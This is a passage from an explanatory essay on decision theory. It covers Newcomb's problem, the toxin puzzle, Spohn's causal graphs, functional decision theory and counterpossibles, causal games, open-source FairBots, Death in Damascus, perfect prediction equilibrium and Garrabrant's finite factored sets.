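Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows why those other effects might matter. In Spohn's telling, a scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness but no lasting harm. A brain scan detects the intention, and the reward doesn't depend on whether they drink. By noon they have no reason to drink, and since they can foresee this, it seems they can't sincerely form the intention.

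Spohn argues that deciding before midnight causes both the reward and the drinking. The money outweighs the sickness, so the rational decision is to drink. A person who has really decided refuses to reconsider, and therefore drinks at noon. Here the decision causes the reward, so a causal decision theorist can count the reward in its favor. The difficulty is that, at noon, the person could avoid getting sick by reconsidering. Spohn replies that somebody who plans to reconsider hasn't decided.

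#### How Spohn gets one-boxing

In Newcomb's problem, write C for the decision situation, D for the act, P for the prediction and U for the payoff. The 2012 argument then has five steps:

1. Draw the reflexive graph, with the arrows C → D, C → P, D → U and P → U. They are all causal, and none runs backwards in time.
2. Remove C, because the agent is already in that situation and knows it. D and P remain correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them.
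3. Point this arrow from D to P, even though P happened earlier.
4. Delete any arrows into D, as CDT does when an agent chooses. The arrow D → P survives.
5. Choose the act with the highest expected payoff in the remaining graph. With a reliable predictor, that is one-boxing.

The argument depends on step 3. Spohn's usual rule for removing a common cause points the new arrow from the earlier event to the later one. Here that arrow would be P → D, which step 4 would delete, and the agent would two-box. Spohn makes an exception because an effect of C that came after D would keep its link to D, and the timing shouldn't matter.

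A two-boxer can agree about the timing and still cut the link in both cases. In the graph from step 1, do(D) leaves P unchanged whether P comes before or after D. The better argument for one-boxing is that the agent settles C as well as D, and C causes P. It is plausible that the agent settles C in the toxin puzzle, where the scientist asks for an early decision. In Newcomb's problem, though, the agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has left. Spohn suggests that such an agent was committed to one-boxing all along without having thought about it, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He admits this may be the weak part of his account.

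#### A cause further back

The philosopher Ellery Eells had used a similar graph in 1982 to defend two-boxing. In it, an unknown factor X causes both the prediction and the decision situation, and the decision situation causes the act. An agent who knows their own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about X from the act. The act then gives them no evidence about the prediction, so they two-box even if they follow EDT. Spohn accepts this reasoning for Eells's graph but thinks the graph misrepresents the problem.

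The difference between the two graphs is a problem for dependency equilibria. Spohn suggests that Ann's and Bob's decision situations in the prisoner's dilemma are "somehow jointly caused". If a separate factor, such as a shared upbringing, causes both situations, we get Eells's graph with Bob's move in place of the prediction. Ann knows her own situation, so she learns nothing more about Bob from her act, and she should defect. The argument about Newcomb's problem carries over only if Ann's decision situation causes Bob's act and Bob's situation causes Ann's act. That brings back the loop, unless they somehow act from a single shared decision situation.

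Spohn describes the players as "entangled" and says they can maintain the entanglement and cooperate, or break it and defect. But if Ann can break it while Bob maintains it, she gets 5. The 2007 paper only sketches why she shouldn't do this, appealing to a theory of commitment that would work without outside penalties.

Spohn improves on a simpler argument for cooperation that Lawrence Davis gave in 1977. Davis argued that two players in the same situation will act alike, so only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible, and mutual cooperation is better. As Spohn points out, mutual defection also fits the premise that they act alike, and the argument doesn't cover players in different situations. Dependency equilibria don't require the players or their payoffs to be alike.

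### One node for a computation

Two copies of a program can act fairly literally from the same decision situation, because both run the same computation. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argues that a causal graph should have a node for the output of such a computation, and uses an example with two calculators to show why.

Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to compute 678 × 987. Somebody has inspected every transistor in both machines but hasn't done the multiplication. They know only that the answer is 669,186 or 669,168, and they give each a probability of 50%. In a standard causal graph, knowing the full physical state of both machines makes any remaining uncertainty about the two displays independent. There would then be a 25% chance that the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168, even though anyone who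 trusts the calculators expects the displays to match.

The machines may share an ordinary common cause, such as the factory that made them, but the person has already accounted for this by inspecting them. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. The node represents the person's uncertainty about what follows from things they already know, not a physical influence on the machines. Someone who could see every consequence of their beliefs wouldn't need it.

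For Newcomb's problem, let F be the output of the agent's decision procedure. The arrows are:

- F → D, because the agent does what the procedure outputs;
- F → P, because the predictor works out what the procedure outputs;
- D → U and P → U, as before.

No arrow connects D and P directly. In the twin dilemma, F has an arrow to each twin's move, and both moves have arrows to the payoff. Neither graph has a cycle.

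In *Timeless decision theory* and its successor, FDT, the agent chooses as if setting F. In Newcomb's problem, do(F = one-box) makes the agent one-box and gives a 99% chance that the box is full, while do(F = two-box) lowers that chance to 1%. In the twin dilemma, do(F = cooperate) makes both twins cooperate, and do(F = defect) makes both defect. The agent therefore one-boxes and cooperates.

EDT gives the same answers here. No arrows lead into F in these graphs, so intervening on F deletes nothing and gives the same result as conditioning on it. FDT differs from EDT in which correlations it counts. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a pink calculator in Paris and, by coincidence, another pink one in Tokyo, both working out the same sum. If the Paris owner had bought a green calculator, the Tokyo one would still be pink. But if the sum had a different answer, both displays would change. They call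 this second kind of link *subjunctive dependence*, and treat ordinary causal dependence as a special case of it.

A gene that causes both smoking and cancer differs from a predictor in the same way. The predictor works out what the agent's procedure will output, so F has an arrow to the prediction. The gene doesn't do this, so F has no arrow to the cancer, and an agent who follows FDT can smoke even though it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

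### Evidence or influence

A causal decision theorist can accept the node F and still two-box or defect against a twin. Because F is a common cause, the act is evidence about the forecast or the twin's move, but intervening on the act changes neither. On this view, describing F as a computation doesn't give the act any influence over them.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such interventions are impossible. To imagine two-boxing while the forecast stays fixed, the agent must imagine the same procedure giving one output in the agent's head and another in the predictor's model. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays the wrong sum. If the predictor is perfect, a two-boxer who says "I would have got nothing by taking one box" is describing a case in which the predictor made a mistake.

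But such an intervention is physically possible. A stray particle could flip a bit in one calculator, and somebody could grab the agent's hand. Every use of do(D) overrides whatever normally produces D, even in cases where nobody disputes CDT's advice. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that a deliberating agent shouldn't think of its choice as an override of this kind.

One argument is based on advance commitments. Suppose an agent who follows CDT could bind itself to one-box before the forecast, or bind itself not to smoke before the cancer develops. It would accept the first offer and refuse the second. So Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem differ in a way that matters, even though CDT's graphs for them are identical except for the labels. The causal theorist can attribute this difference to timing, since only a commitment made before the forecast can affect it. The argument is therefore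 more persuasive to someone who already thinks that a rational agent should act as it would have bound itself to act.

Yudkowsky also accuses the causal theorist of using two different graphs. Bob watches a thousand people play Newcomb's problem and correctly infers from each choice what is in the box. When Bob's own turn comes, he treats his choice as unconnected to the contents, and Yudkowsky asks why he thinks he is a special case. Bob could reply that he asks two questions about every player, what the choice indicates about the box and whether forcing a different choice would have changed the contents. When another player one-boxes, he concludes that the box is probably full, but also that forcing the player to two-box wouldn't have changed that. He applies the second question to himself because he is choosing, not predicting.

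The two sides also disagree about dominance. Two-boxing dominates if we hold the forecast fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares instead hold fixed how the forecast depends on the procedure, and they say that an FDT agent never takes an option that is dominated in this sense. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing then always yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing always yields $1,000. With a 99% predictor, one-boxing no longer dominates, because in the 1% of cases where the forecast is wrong, one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,001,000. One-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, but that doesn't make it dominant. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that each theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't decide between them.

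### Setting a mathematical fact

If a procedure outputs "one-box" on a given input, it does so in every possible world, just as 678 × 987 is always 669,186. Asking what would happen if it output "two-box" means supposing that a mathematical truth is false. Philosophers call such a supposition a *counterpossible*.

An ordinary intervention is easier to understand than a change to a fact of arithmetic, because the parts of a causal system can change separately. Pushing down the needle of a barometer doesn't change the weather. Facts of arithmetic all follow from the same axioms, so if 678 × 987 were 669,168 instead of 669,186, it isn't clear whether 987 × 678 or 678 × 988 would change too. We can't find out by deriving consequences from the false equation, because in classical logic it and the axioms together imply every statement.

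Yudkowsky and Soares want an operation that takes any logical sentence and works out what the world would be like if it were true, but they don't know how to define one. Their version of FDT instead uses Pearl's do-operation on a graph that already shows what depends on F. The calculation is routine once the graph is drawn, but drawing the graph requires answering the hard question of what would change if F were different.

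They describe the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may well be impossible for the conjecture to be false. An agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's procedure had a different output, so it doesn't need a theory of all counterpossibles.

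The comparison with mathematicians works best while the answer is unknown. Yudkowsky points out that people could reason coherently about a world in which Fermat's last theorem was false until the theorem was proved, when the supposition began to lead to a visible contradiction. An FDT agent must be able to consider two-boxing even if it is almost certain that it will one-box. Uncertainty about a computation justifies the node F and explains how to condition on it, but doesn't explain how to set F to a value that the agent believes is wrong.

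An agent cannot avoid counterpossibles by asking, "What if I used a different procedure?" A person could use a different procedure, but the predictor modelled the agent's actual one. For the forecast to change, the agent must also imagine that the predictor's model of the actual procedure gives a different answer, which is again a counterpossible.

#### Learning what depends on what

Even with a satisfactory definition, the agent would still need to find out what depends on F. In MacDermott and colleagues' comparison, EDT needs only records of similar agents, while CDT and its updateless version need experiments that assign acts or decision rules at random. FDT needs the effects of logical interventions, and nobody yet knows how an agent could learn these, even in principle.

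In the twin dilemma, an experimenter can change the source code before the computer makes the two copies, which changes how both twins act. But this replaces the procedure with another one, so it doesn't show what would happen if the *same* procedure had a different output. The experiment also can't be done on calculators that two civilizations built independently, because they have no shared source to change.

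MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Updateless EDT conditions on the agent's decision rule and ignores what the agent has observed, so it needs correlations but no logical interventions. It also avoids a well-known mistake that ordinary EDT makes in *XOR blackmail*, a case Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein.

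In this case, a homeowner may have termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the house has them and sends a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these is true:

- there are no termites, and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter;
- there are termites, and the homeowner won't pay.

Once the letter arrives, paying is proof that there are no termites, so a homeowner who follows EDT pays, even though paying has no effect on the termites. If 1% of houses have termites, homeowners who would refuse to pay lose an average of $10,000 to termites. Those who would pay lose the same $10,000 and also pay $1,000 in the 99% of cases without termites, for an average of $10,990. Updateless EDT recommends refusing because it compares these averages. FDT also recommends refusing, because F has an arrow to the letter but not to the termites.

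The substitute could still go wrong if an agent's decision rule were correlated with something that doesn't depend on the rule, as in the smoking-gene story. MacDermott and colleagues reply that philosophers doubt whether that story is well defined. Yudkowsky and Soares have similar doubts, because if everybody in the population followed EDT and knew the story, nobody would smoke, and smoking could no longer be correlated with the gene.

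### When the computations differ

A single node F can represent the common cause when the two programs are exact copies. But two FairBots with different source code don't share a single computation, so there is no obvious node to set.

Yudkowsky allows different computations to share a node if they provably give the same answer. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time gives 5,050, and so does the shortcut that the young Carl Friedrich Gauss is said to have used. A predictor may likewise use a faster method that provably gives the same result as the agent's reasoning.

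This rule lets two FairBots share a node, since both provably cooperate. But CooperateBot also provably cooperates, because it does nothing else. If all three shared a node, supposing that a FairBot defected would mean supposing that CooperateBot defected too. We could limit the rule to equivalences that the agent proves before it knows what either program does, but then whether two programs shared a node would depend on the order in which the agent proved things.

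Most predictors are right most of the time but don't prove anything about the agent. Yudkowsky gives the prediction of such a predictor its own node and draws an arrow to it from the agent's computation. The arrow points this way because changing the computation would change the prediction, but not vice versa. He calls this somewhat ad hoc, and says causal graphs aren't obviously suited to representing uncertainty about mathematics.

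The rule gives the arrow a clear direction when only one party predicts the other. If Ann and Bob each base their move on an imperfect prediction of the other's, changing either one's computation would change the other's move. By the same reasoning, there should be an arrow in each direction.

MacDermott and colleagues face a similar choice even with exact twins, because their graph has a separate node for each twin's policy. If setting a policy means changing one compiled program, the shared source code is an ordinary common cause and the policies don't affect each other. If it means changing how the code compiles everywhere, there is an arrow from the agent's policy to the twin's. From the twin's point of view, the arrow runs the other way. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the two policies could cause each other, but draw only the arrow that the agent needs for its own decision.

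## Can an equilibrium stand in for the loop?

In many games where neither player can see or predict what the other does, Ann's best move depends on Bob's, and Bob's best move depends on Ann's. Game theorists usually deal with this circle by looking for an equilibrium, a stable combination of choices, without asking which choice comes first.

### Best responses

A strategy is a *best response* if no other strategy would earn the player more, given the other players' strategies. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. Replacing each strategy in such a pair with a best response to the other can return the same pair, so Hedges (2017), in *Coherence for lenses and open games*, describes Nash equilibria as fixed points of the best-response function.

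In the prisoner's dilemma, the step leads to mutual defection from any starting point. In matching pennies, the first player wants the coins to match and the second wants them to differ, so the step cycles from heads-heads to heads-tails, tails-tails, tails-heads and back to heads-heads, with the first player's coin listed first.

Matching pennies does have an equilibrium if the players may randomise. Let q be the probability that the second player shows heads. The first player wins with probability q by showing heads and 1 − q by showing tails. If q is above 1/2, the first player should always show heads, but then the second should always show tails. Similar reasoning rules out any q below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the first player does equally well with heads or tails, so tossing the coin is also a best response. The same argument applies to the second player, so the only fixed point is for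 both to toss their coins.

A coordination game has too many fixed points. In Bach or Stravinsky, it is an equilibrium for both players to go to Bach, or for both to go to Stravinsky. In a third equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite two thirds of the time. They meet only 4/9 of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, less than the 1 either would get from always meeting at the concert they like less.

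### Causal games

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) represents this circle in a causal graph. Its *causal games* can have the same two levels as the mechanised graph of transparent Newcomb, with a node above each decision for the agent's decision rule. In the Newcomb graph, an arrow ran from the agent's rule to the predictor's mechanism but not back. In a game, each player's rule may depend on the other's, so the rule nodes can form a cycle even though the events below them do not.

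They illustrate this with a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether the worker has a degree, but not whether they are hard-working, and decides whether to hire them. The payoffs are:

- The worker gets 5 for a job. University costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy worker 2.
- The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker. It loses 2 by hiring a lazy worker and 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

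The worker's best rule depends on whether the firm rewards degrees, and the firm's best rule depends on who gets them. There are three kinds of equilibrium:

| Who goes to university | Whom the firm hires | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Everyone without a degree, and graduates with any probability | 5 |
| Half of the hard workers | All graduates, and 80% of the others | 4 |
| Everybody | All graduates, and at most 60% of the others | 3.5 |

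The middle row shows how two rules can support each other. If half of the hard workers go to university, one in three people without degrees is hard-working. The firm loses 1/3 on average whether it hires or rejects such a person, so it is willing to hire 80% of them. At that rate, a hard worker expects 0.8 × 5 = 4 without a degree and 5 − 1 = 4 with one, so they are willing to choose at random.

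If nobody goes to university, it makes no difference to the firm how it would treat graduates, so several rules are equally good for it. A structural equation would have to give the firm exactly one rule for each rule the worker might have. Hammond and colleagues therefore use *rationality relations*, which list all the rules an agent might choose, given the other rules and the payoffs. A combination of rules that satisfies every relation is a *rational outcome*. If each agent makes one decision and the relations require best responses, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. Other relations can describe agents who settle for a rule that is good enough.

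There may be several solutions or none, as in a cyclic structural model. Hammond and colleagues give a set of answers, or ask whether something is true in every equilibrium, without trying to select a single equilibrium.

#### Before or after the rules are chosen

In an ordinary causal graph, we assume we can change one variable's table and leave the others alone. This assumption fails in games, because a player who learns that another player's rule has changed may change their own. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on whether the players know about it when they choose their rules.

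Suppose that, in the equilibrium where nobody goes to university, the firm's rule is to reject any graduate. Someone then forces every worker to get a degree.

- **The firm has already chosen its rule.** It rejects everybody. The worker pays 1.5 on average for university and gets no job, for an expected payoff of −1.5.
- **The firm knows before choosing its rule.** Half of the graduates will be hard workers, so hiring a graduate earns the firm 0.5 on average and rejecting one costs it 0.5. It hires them all, and the worker expects 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

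The firm sees the same degrees in both cases. In the graph, the first intervention sets the worker's decision and leaves both rules unchanged. The second sets the worker's rule, and the arrow from that rule to the firm's lets the firm respond. Similarly, intervening on D and on R gave different answers in transparent Newcomb because the predictor's behaviour depends on the agent's rule.

Setting a rule also differs from learning that an agent has it. Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, regardless of how hard-working they are. No equilibrium contains this rule, so conditioning on it gives no answer, but intervening to set it does. Degrees then carry no information about the worker, the firm hires everybody, and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

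*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to interventions that only some players know about, and uses them to study commitment, where a player gains an advantage by fixing a policy before the game begins. If one concertgoer commits to Bach and the other knows it, the first person's rule no longer depends on the second's. That breaks the cycle, and both go to Bach. If the other person doesn't know, the commitment achieves nothing.

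### Stable choices and choices that respond

In all these games, the players choose rules in the light of what they expect from each other. Open-source programs can go further and base a move on what the other program will actually do. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* lists four ways in which two decisions, A and B, can be related:

| Can A depend on B? | Can B depend on A? | Example |
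|---|---|---|
| No | No | Two prisoners in separate cells |
| No | Yes | A moves first and B sees the move |
| Yes | No | B moves first and A sees the move |
| Yes | Yes | Two FairBots |

A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player would want to change their choice after learning the other's. It doesn't require either player to know the other's choice beforehand. A FairBot, by contrast, cooperates because it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates.

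Mutual cooperation between FairBots isn't a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. The test for a Nash equilibrium holds one player's cooperation fixed, so the other would gain by defecting, but a FairBot wouldn't cooperate with a program that defects. Every Nash equilibrium can be the result of a program equilibrium, since the players can submit programs that ignore each other and play the equilibrium strategies. But some program equilibria, such as a pair of FairBots, lead to outcomes that aren't Nash equilibria of the original game.

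The people who submit the programs are still playing an ordinary game, in which a pair of FairBots *is* a Nash equilibrium. But to fill in that game's payoff table, we must first know what two FairBots do when they meet. We can't work that out from the equilibrium concept and need Löb's theorem instead, so the equilibrium doesn't replace the loop here.

#### Wires that bend only one way

*Compositional game theory* builds large games out of small ones, and its diagrams can represent every relation in the table except the last. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Game Theory*, introduced its basic unit, the *open game*. We can picture it as a box with four wires:

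- Two wires run forwards. One brings in what the players in the box observe, and the other carries out their moves.
- Two wires run backwards. One brings in the payoffs that result from the moves, and the other passes values back to earlier boxes.

The backward wires don't send messages into the past. They carry future values that the players reason about when choosing.

In the diagram of the prisoner's dilemma, the players are two boxes side by side, and their moves run forwards into the payoff table. The payoffs leave the table on forward wires, which then bend backwards to the players. This bend represents acting for the sake of a consequence. No wire may bend from backwards to forwards, because that would let a player observe a value that depends on what happens later.

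The ban follows from how Ghani and colleagues define an open game. The moves that leave a box depend on its players' strategies and observations, but not on the values that come back. Once we fix the strategies, we can work out the values on the forward wires in order, then those on the backward wires, so there is never a loop to solve. A piece that turned a backward wire forward would have to send out a value before receiving it. Players' best responses still depend on each other in a circle, but only in the test for an equilibrium, which compares whole sets of strategies.

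*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* suggests that the ban is meant to exclude loops like the FairBots'. To represent these loops, the essay proposes adding a module that searches for proofs or acts as a reflective oracle. The module's prediction could then reach the players on an ordinary forward wire. But the prediction may be missing or wrong, as FairBot's failure to match ContrarianBot showed.

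### Death in Damascus

A single agent can face a similar circle while deciding. In a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written down where they will meet, based on a very reliable prediction of where the man will be. *Can you control the past?* mentions this as a case where CDT becomes unstable if the agent recalculates after each change of mind.

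Suppose that the prediction is right 99% of the time, and let a be the man's own probability that he will go to Aleppo. The chance that Death is waiting there is

0.99a + 0.01(1 − a) = 0.01 + 0.98a.

CDT holds the chance that Death is in Aleppo fixed while comparing the two cities. If the man is 90% sure that he will go to Aleppo, Death is there with probability 89.2%, so Damascus looks much safer. But if he then decides to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks safer. EDT doesn't have this instability, because the man's chance of surviving is 1% given either choice.

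In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow calls a decision between two options *self-undermining* if each option would look worse than the other once chosen, and *self-reinforcing* if each would look better once chosen. The man in Damascus faces a self-undermining decision. He is in effect playing matching pennies against Death, who wants to match his choice. If Death were instead a benefactor he hoped to meet, the decision would be self-reinforcing and would resemble a coordination game.

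#### Deliberation as a process

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed treating deliberation as a process that can reach an equilibrium. The agent starts with a probability for each act, uses those probabilities to work out what each act is worth, shifts some probability towards the better act, and repeats. In the Damascus case, going to Aleppo is better than staying by 0.98 − 1.96a, where a is the man's probability of going. If he changes a by a quarter of this difference at each step, a falls from 90% to 70%, 60% and 55%, and approaches 50%. If he instead jumped to whichever city looked better, he would keep switching between the two forever.

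Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce developed versions of CDT that use this kind of deliberation. Joyce argues that a rational agent should choose only after considering all the available information, including what their own leanings reveal. Brad Armendt allows an agent to stop earlier if further thought would take too much time or effort.

At the equilibrium, both cities have the same expected utility under CDT, with a 50% chance of survival in each. But whichever city the man picks, he should expect to find Death there 99% of the time, unless he decides by a coin toss that Death can't foresee. So the equilibrium makes CDT's advice stable without making the man any safer. Gallow thinks cases like this give reason to doubt standard CDT, and prefers a version whose advice doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks he is to choose each act.

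The process can also run in a circle of three. In Gallow's example, an agent may take one of three boxes, A, B or C. If a predictor forecast A, there is $100 in B and a bill for $100 in C. A forecast of B puts the money in C and the bill in A, and a forecast of C puts the money in A and the bill in B. The forecast is right 80% of the time, and the errors are evenly split. If a, b and c are the agent's probabilities of taking each box, CDT values the boxes at

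70(c − b) for A, 70(a − c) for B and 70(b − a) for C.

Leaning towards A makes B the best choice, leaning towards B makes C the best, and leaning towards C makes A the best. The only equilibrium gives each box a probability of 1/3. But if we take away C, B is worth $70 more than A however the agent is leaning. C is likewise always better than B when A is missing, and A is always better than C when B is missing. So whichever box CDT permits when all three are available, it forbids when the only alternative is the box that is better in a pairwise choice.

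This seems irrational, like switching from steak to chicken on hearing that there is also fish. Gallow argues that causal theorists can avoid this charge of irrationality with a better account of when one decision is a smaller version of another. The agent may still pay to change boxes again and again. Gallow compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which each choice is rational but the series predictably leads to ruin.

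#### Can deliberation reconcile EDT and CDT?

In Newcomb's problem, a deliberating agent who follows CDT goes straight to two-boxing. An EDT agent's choice is harder to predict. Skyrms used a model of deliberation to test Eells's claim that self-knowledge leads followers of EDT to two-box, and the claim failed.

Let t be the agent's probability of two-boxing, and let g be the chance of a full box given one-boxing minus the chance given two-boxing. As in Sjölander's analysis, EDT favours one-boxing whenever g is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that g shrinks to zero as t approaches 0 or 1, because an agent who is nearly certain of its act learns little from performing it.

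Suppose the gap is g = 3.92t(1 − t), which is 0.98 when the agent is undecided. The undecided agent starts moving towards one-boxing. When t has fallen to about 1 in 3,900, the gap is 0.001 and the two acts are equally good. If t fell further, two-boxing would look better and t would rise again. The agent therefore stays there, almost sure to one-box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent who starts nearly certain to two-box ends up two-boxing.

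*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) instead lets the gap shrink as agents deliberate, whichever act they are leaning towards, because deliberation teaches them about their own attitudes. The agent may move towards one-boxing at first. But the gap keeps shrinking even when the two acts are equally good, because the agent still has something to learn. Once the gap is below 0.001, the agent reverses direction and becomes certain to two-box, in agreement with CDT. In one version of the model, the agent also becomes certain that the opaque box is empty.

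This reconciliation is one-sided, since EDT switches to two-boxing and the agent can expect to leave with $1,000. It also depends on the gap becoming small enough. If the predictor knows something about how the agent decides that the agent can't discover by thinking, a large gap may remain, in which case EDT still recommends one-boxing. Huttegger accepts this, but says that such agents don't act "with integrity", because something besides their beliefs, desires and decision rule influences their choice. Lewis had already objected that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Newcomb's problem leaves open whether the predictor knows more than the agent can learn, so the model doesn't show what every follower of EDT should do.

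### Outcomes that survive being foreseen

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposed that when players can foresee each other perfectly, we drop the assumption that the others' strategies stay fixed while one player considers alternatives. In what he calls *projected time*, a player reasons that if they acted differently, earlier players would have foreseen it and acted differently too. In *occurring time*, which is the usual view, the past is fixed while we choose.

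Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, turn this idea into a method for solving games. They illustrate it with a game of trust, in which Peter moves first and Mary sees his move:

- Peter refuses to trust Mary. Both get 0.
- Peter trusts Mary, and then
  - Mary repays him, and both get 1; or
  - Mary cheats, so she gets 2 and Peter gets −1.

The standard method, *backward induction*, starts with the last move. If Peter trusts Mary, she does better by cheating. Peter foresees this and doesn't trust her, so both get 0 when they could each have had 1.

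Fourny and colleagues instead ask which outcomes could still happen if everybody foresaw them:

1. Suppose the players foresee that Mary will cheat. Peter would then refuse, since 0 is better than −1, and Mary would have no chance to cheat. This outcome can't survive being foreseen, so they discard it.
2. Peter now has a choice between 0 for refusing and 1 for trusting, and he trusts Mary.
3. The only outcome left for Mary is to repay him, and both get 1.

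The result is the *perfect prediction equilibrium*, a fixed point in the sense that foreseeing the outcome leads the players to produce it. Fourny and colleagues prove that there is exactly one in every finite game where the players see all earlier moves, nothing happens by chance, and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. It is also *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. But it isn't always better for every player than the outcome of backward induction.

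The method also avoids an awkward feature of backward induction, which relies on assumptions about moves that never happen. In another game, a referee adds dollars to a pot one at a time, and two players take turns choosing whether to take the pot. By backward induction, the first player should take the first dollar, but the argument depends on what rational players would do late in the game, at points they would never reach. In a version where the player who doesn't take the pot also gets more as the game goes on, the pot grows to the end in the perfect prediction equilibrium.

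Ghislain Fourny later extended the idea to games in which players choose at the same time, in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), and to games in which players may not know all the earlier moves, in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019). Some games in which players choose at the same time have no such equilibrium.

#### What stops Mary from cheating?

When Mary's turn comes, Peter has already trusted her. She gets 2 if she cheats and 1 if she repays him, and neither choice can change what he did. This is the two-boxer's argument, and Fourny and colleagues acknowledge that most game theorists accept it. Earlier, in *Temps et rationalité*, Dupuy (1994) connected one-boxing in some Newcomb problems with apparently irrational habits such as the sunk cost fallacy. In all these cases, Dupuy says, the agent claims a power over the past and observes herself as if from outside.

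Fourny and colleagues reply that Mary doesn't need to affect the past. Peter's move and hers are *counterfactually* dependent, which means if she were going to cheat, he would have foreseen it and refused. They regard this assumption and the two-boxer's as equally rational. They compare the two views to two models of competing firms. In one, the firms choose at the same time and each takes the other's output as given. In the other, a leader chooses first and allows for the follower's reaction. A one-boxer reasons like the leader, even though the predictor moved earlier.

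Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, treats the order of moves as uncertain to the agent. A risk-neutral agent should then one-box if their confidence in the predictor exceeds a threshold. As a simple illustration, let s be the agent's probability that the predictor in effect moves second and reacts to the choice. One-boxing is then better by s × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so the agent should one-box if s is above 0.001.

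Calling both assumptions rational doesn't remove the objection, because Mary can still ask which one is true of her situation. The first step of the argument shows that her cheating can't be both foreseen and carried out, but it leaves open the possibility that she cheats and Peter's prediction was wrong. As in transparent Newcomb, perfect prediction is partly an assumption about the agent being predicted, and here it rules out that Mary would cheat after Peter has trusted her.

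We can relax that assumption by letting Peter respond to a fallible prediction of Mary's decision rule. Suppose he predicts correctly with probability m, whichever rule she has, and trusts her only if he expects her to repay. If her rule is to repay, she earns m on average, because he trusts her with probability m and she then gets 1. If her rule is to cheat, she earns 2(1 − m) on average, because he trusts her only when he is wrong and she then gets 2. Repaying is the better rule if m is above 2/3. But once Peter has trusted her, she still gets 1 more by cheating, however good his predictions are.

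## Can different levels of detail undo the loop?

Dupuy's players reason as if Mary's choice came before Peter's, although Peter moves first. Garrabrant proposes a different way to have a choice on both sides of an earlier event, which is to split it into two versions. An act has a coarse description, such as "takes one box", and more detailed ones, such as "takes one box with the left hand after a minute's hesitation". The coarse version may come before an event and the detailed version after it. In the MIRI essay that described the two orders in Newcomb's problem, Garrabrant applied this idea to three loops:

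- In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the act comes before the filling of the boxes, and the physical act comes after it.
- In the open-source prisoner's dilemma, an abstract proof of cooperation comes before the programs' runs.
- In any deliberate choice, a model of the consequences comes before the choice, and the consequences themselves come after it.

The third loop, which also appeared in the umbrella example, is the most common, and it is why Garrabrant wrote that "agency is time travel". In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Filan (2021) gave the example of a move in Go. If a player correctly foresees the result of a move, we may want to draw an arrow from the result to the expectation. Arrows also run from the expectation to the move and from the move to the result, so the three arrows form a circle.

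Garrabrant replied that such loops come from confusing a variable with an abstract copy of itself. If the expected result and the detailed result are separate variables, we can put them in a line with the move between them. But this requires a theory that lets two descriptions of the same event have different places in the order.

### Why a causal graph can't hold both versions

A coarse description is a function of a detailed one, so anyone with a full record of the act can work out whether it was one-boxing. The natural arrow in a causal graph therefore runs from the detailed act to the coarse act, but all three of Garrabrant's examples need the coarse act to come first.

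We could reverse the arrow, so that the coarse act comes first and random details are added to it. But then we could also add a second coarse node at the end:

coarse act → detailed act → second copy of the coarse act.

The second copy always has the same value as the first, so it adds no new possibilities. If the predictor's forecast depends on the first copy, the predictor can fill the box before the detailed act. If the forecast depends on the second copy, the predictor fills the box after the detailed act. The probabilities are the same in both cases, and Garrabrant asks what stops us from swapping the two copies.

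Normally an experiment would distinguish the two copies, because setting the first changes the detailed act and setting the second doesn't. But the second copy is only a description of the act, so to set it independently, an experimenter would have to make "takes one box" true of someone who takes two boxes.

Functions also cause problems for d-separation, a test for finding independences from a graph. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a list of values, their mean and a noisy copy of the mean. Suppose the values are a student's exam marks, and the noisy copy is the average that a careless clerk types into a computer.

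- Once we know the average, the separate marks tell us nothing more about what the clerk typed.
- Once we know the marks, we can calculate the average, so hearing it tells us nothing more about what the clerk typed.
- Without knowing either, we do learn something about the marks from what the clerk typed.

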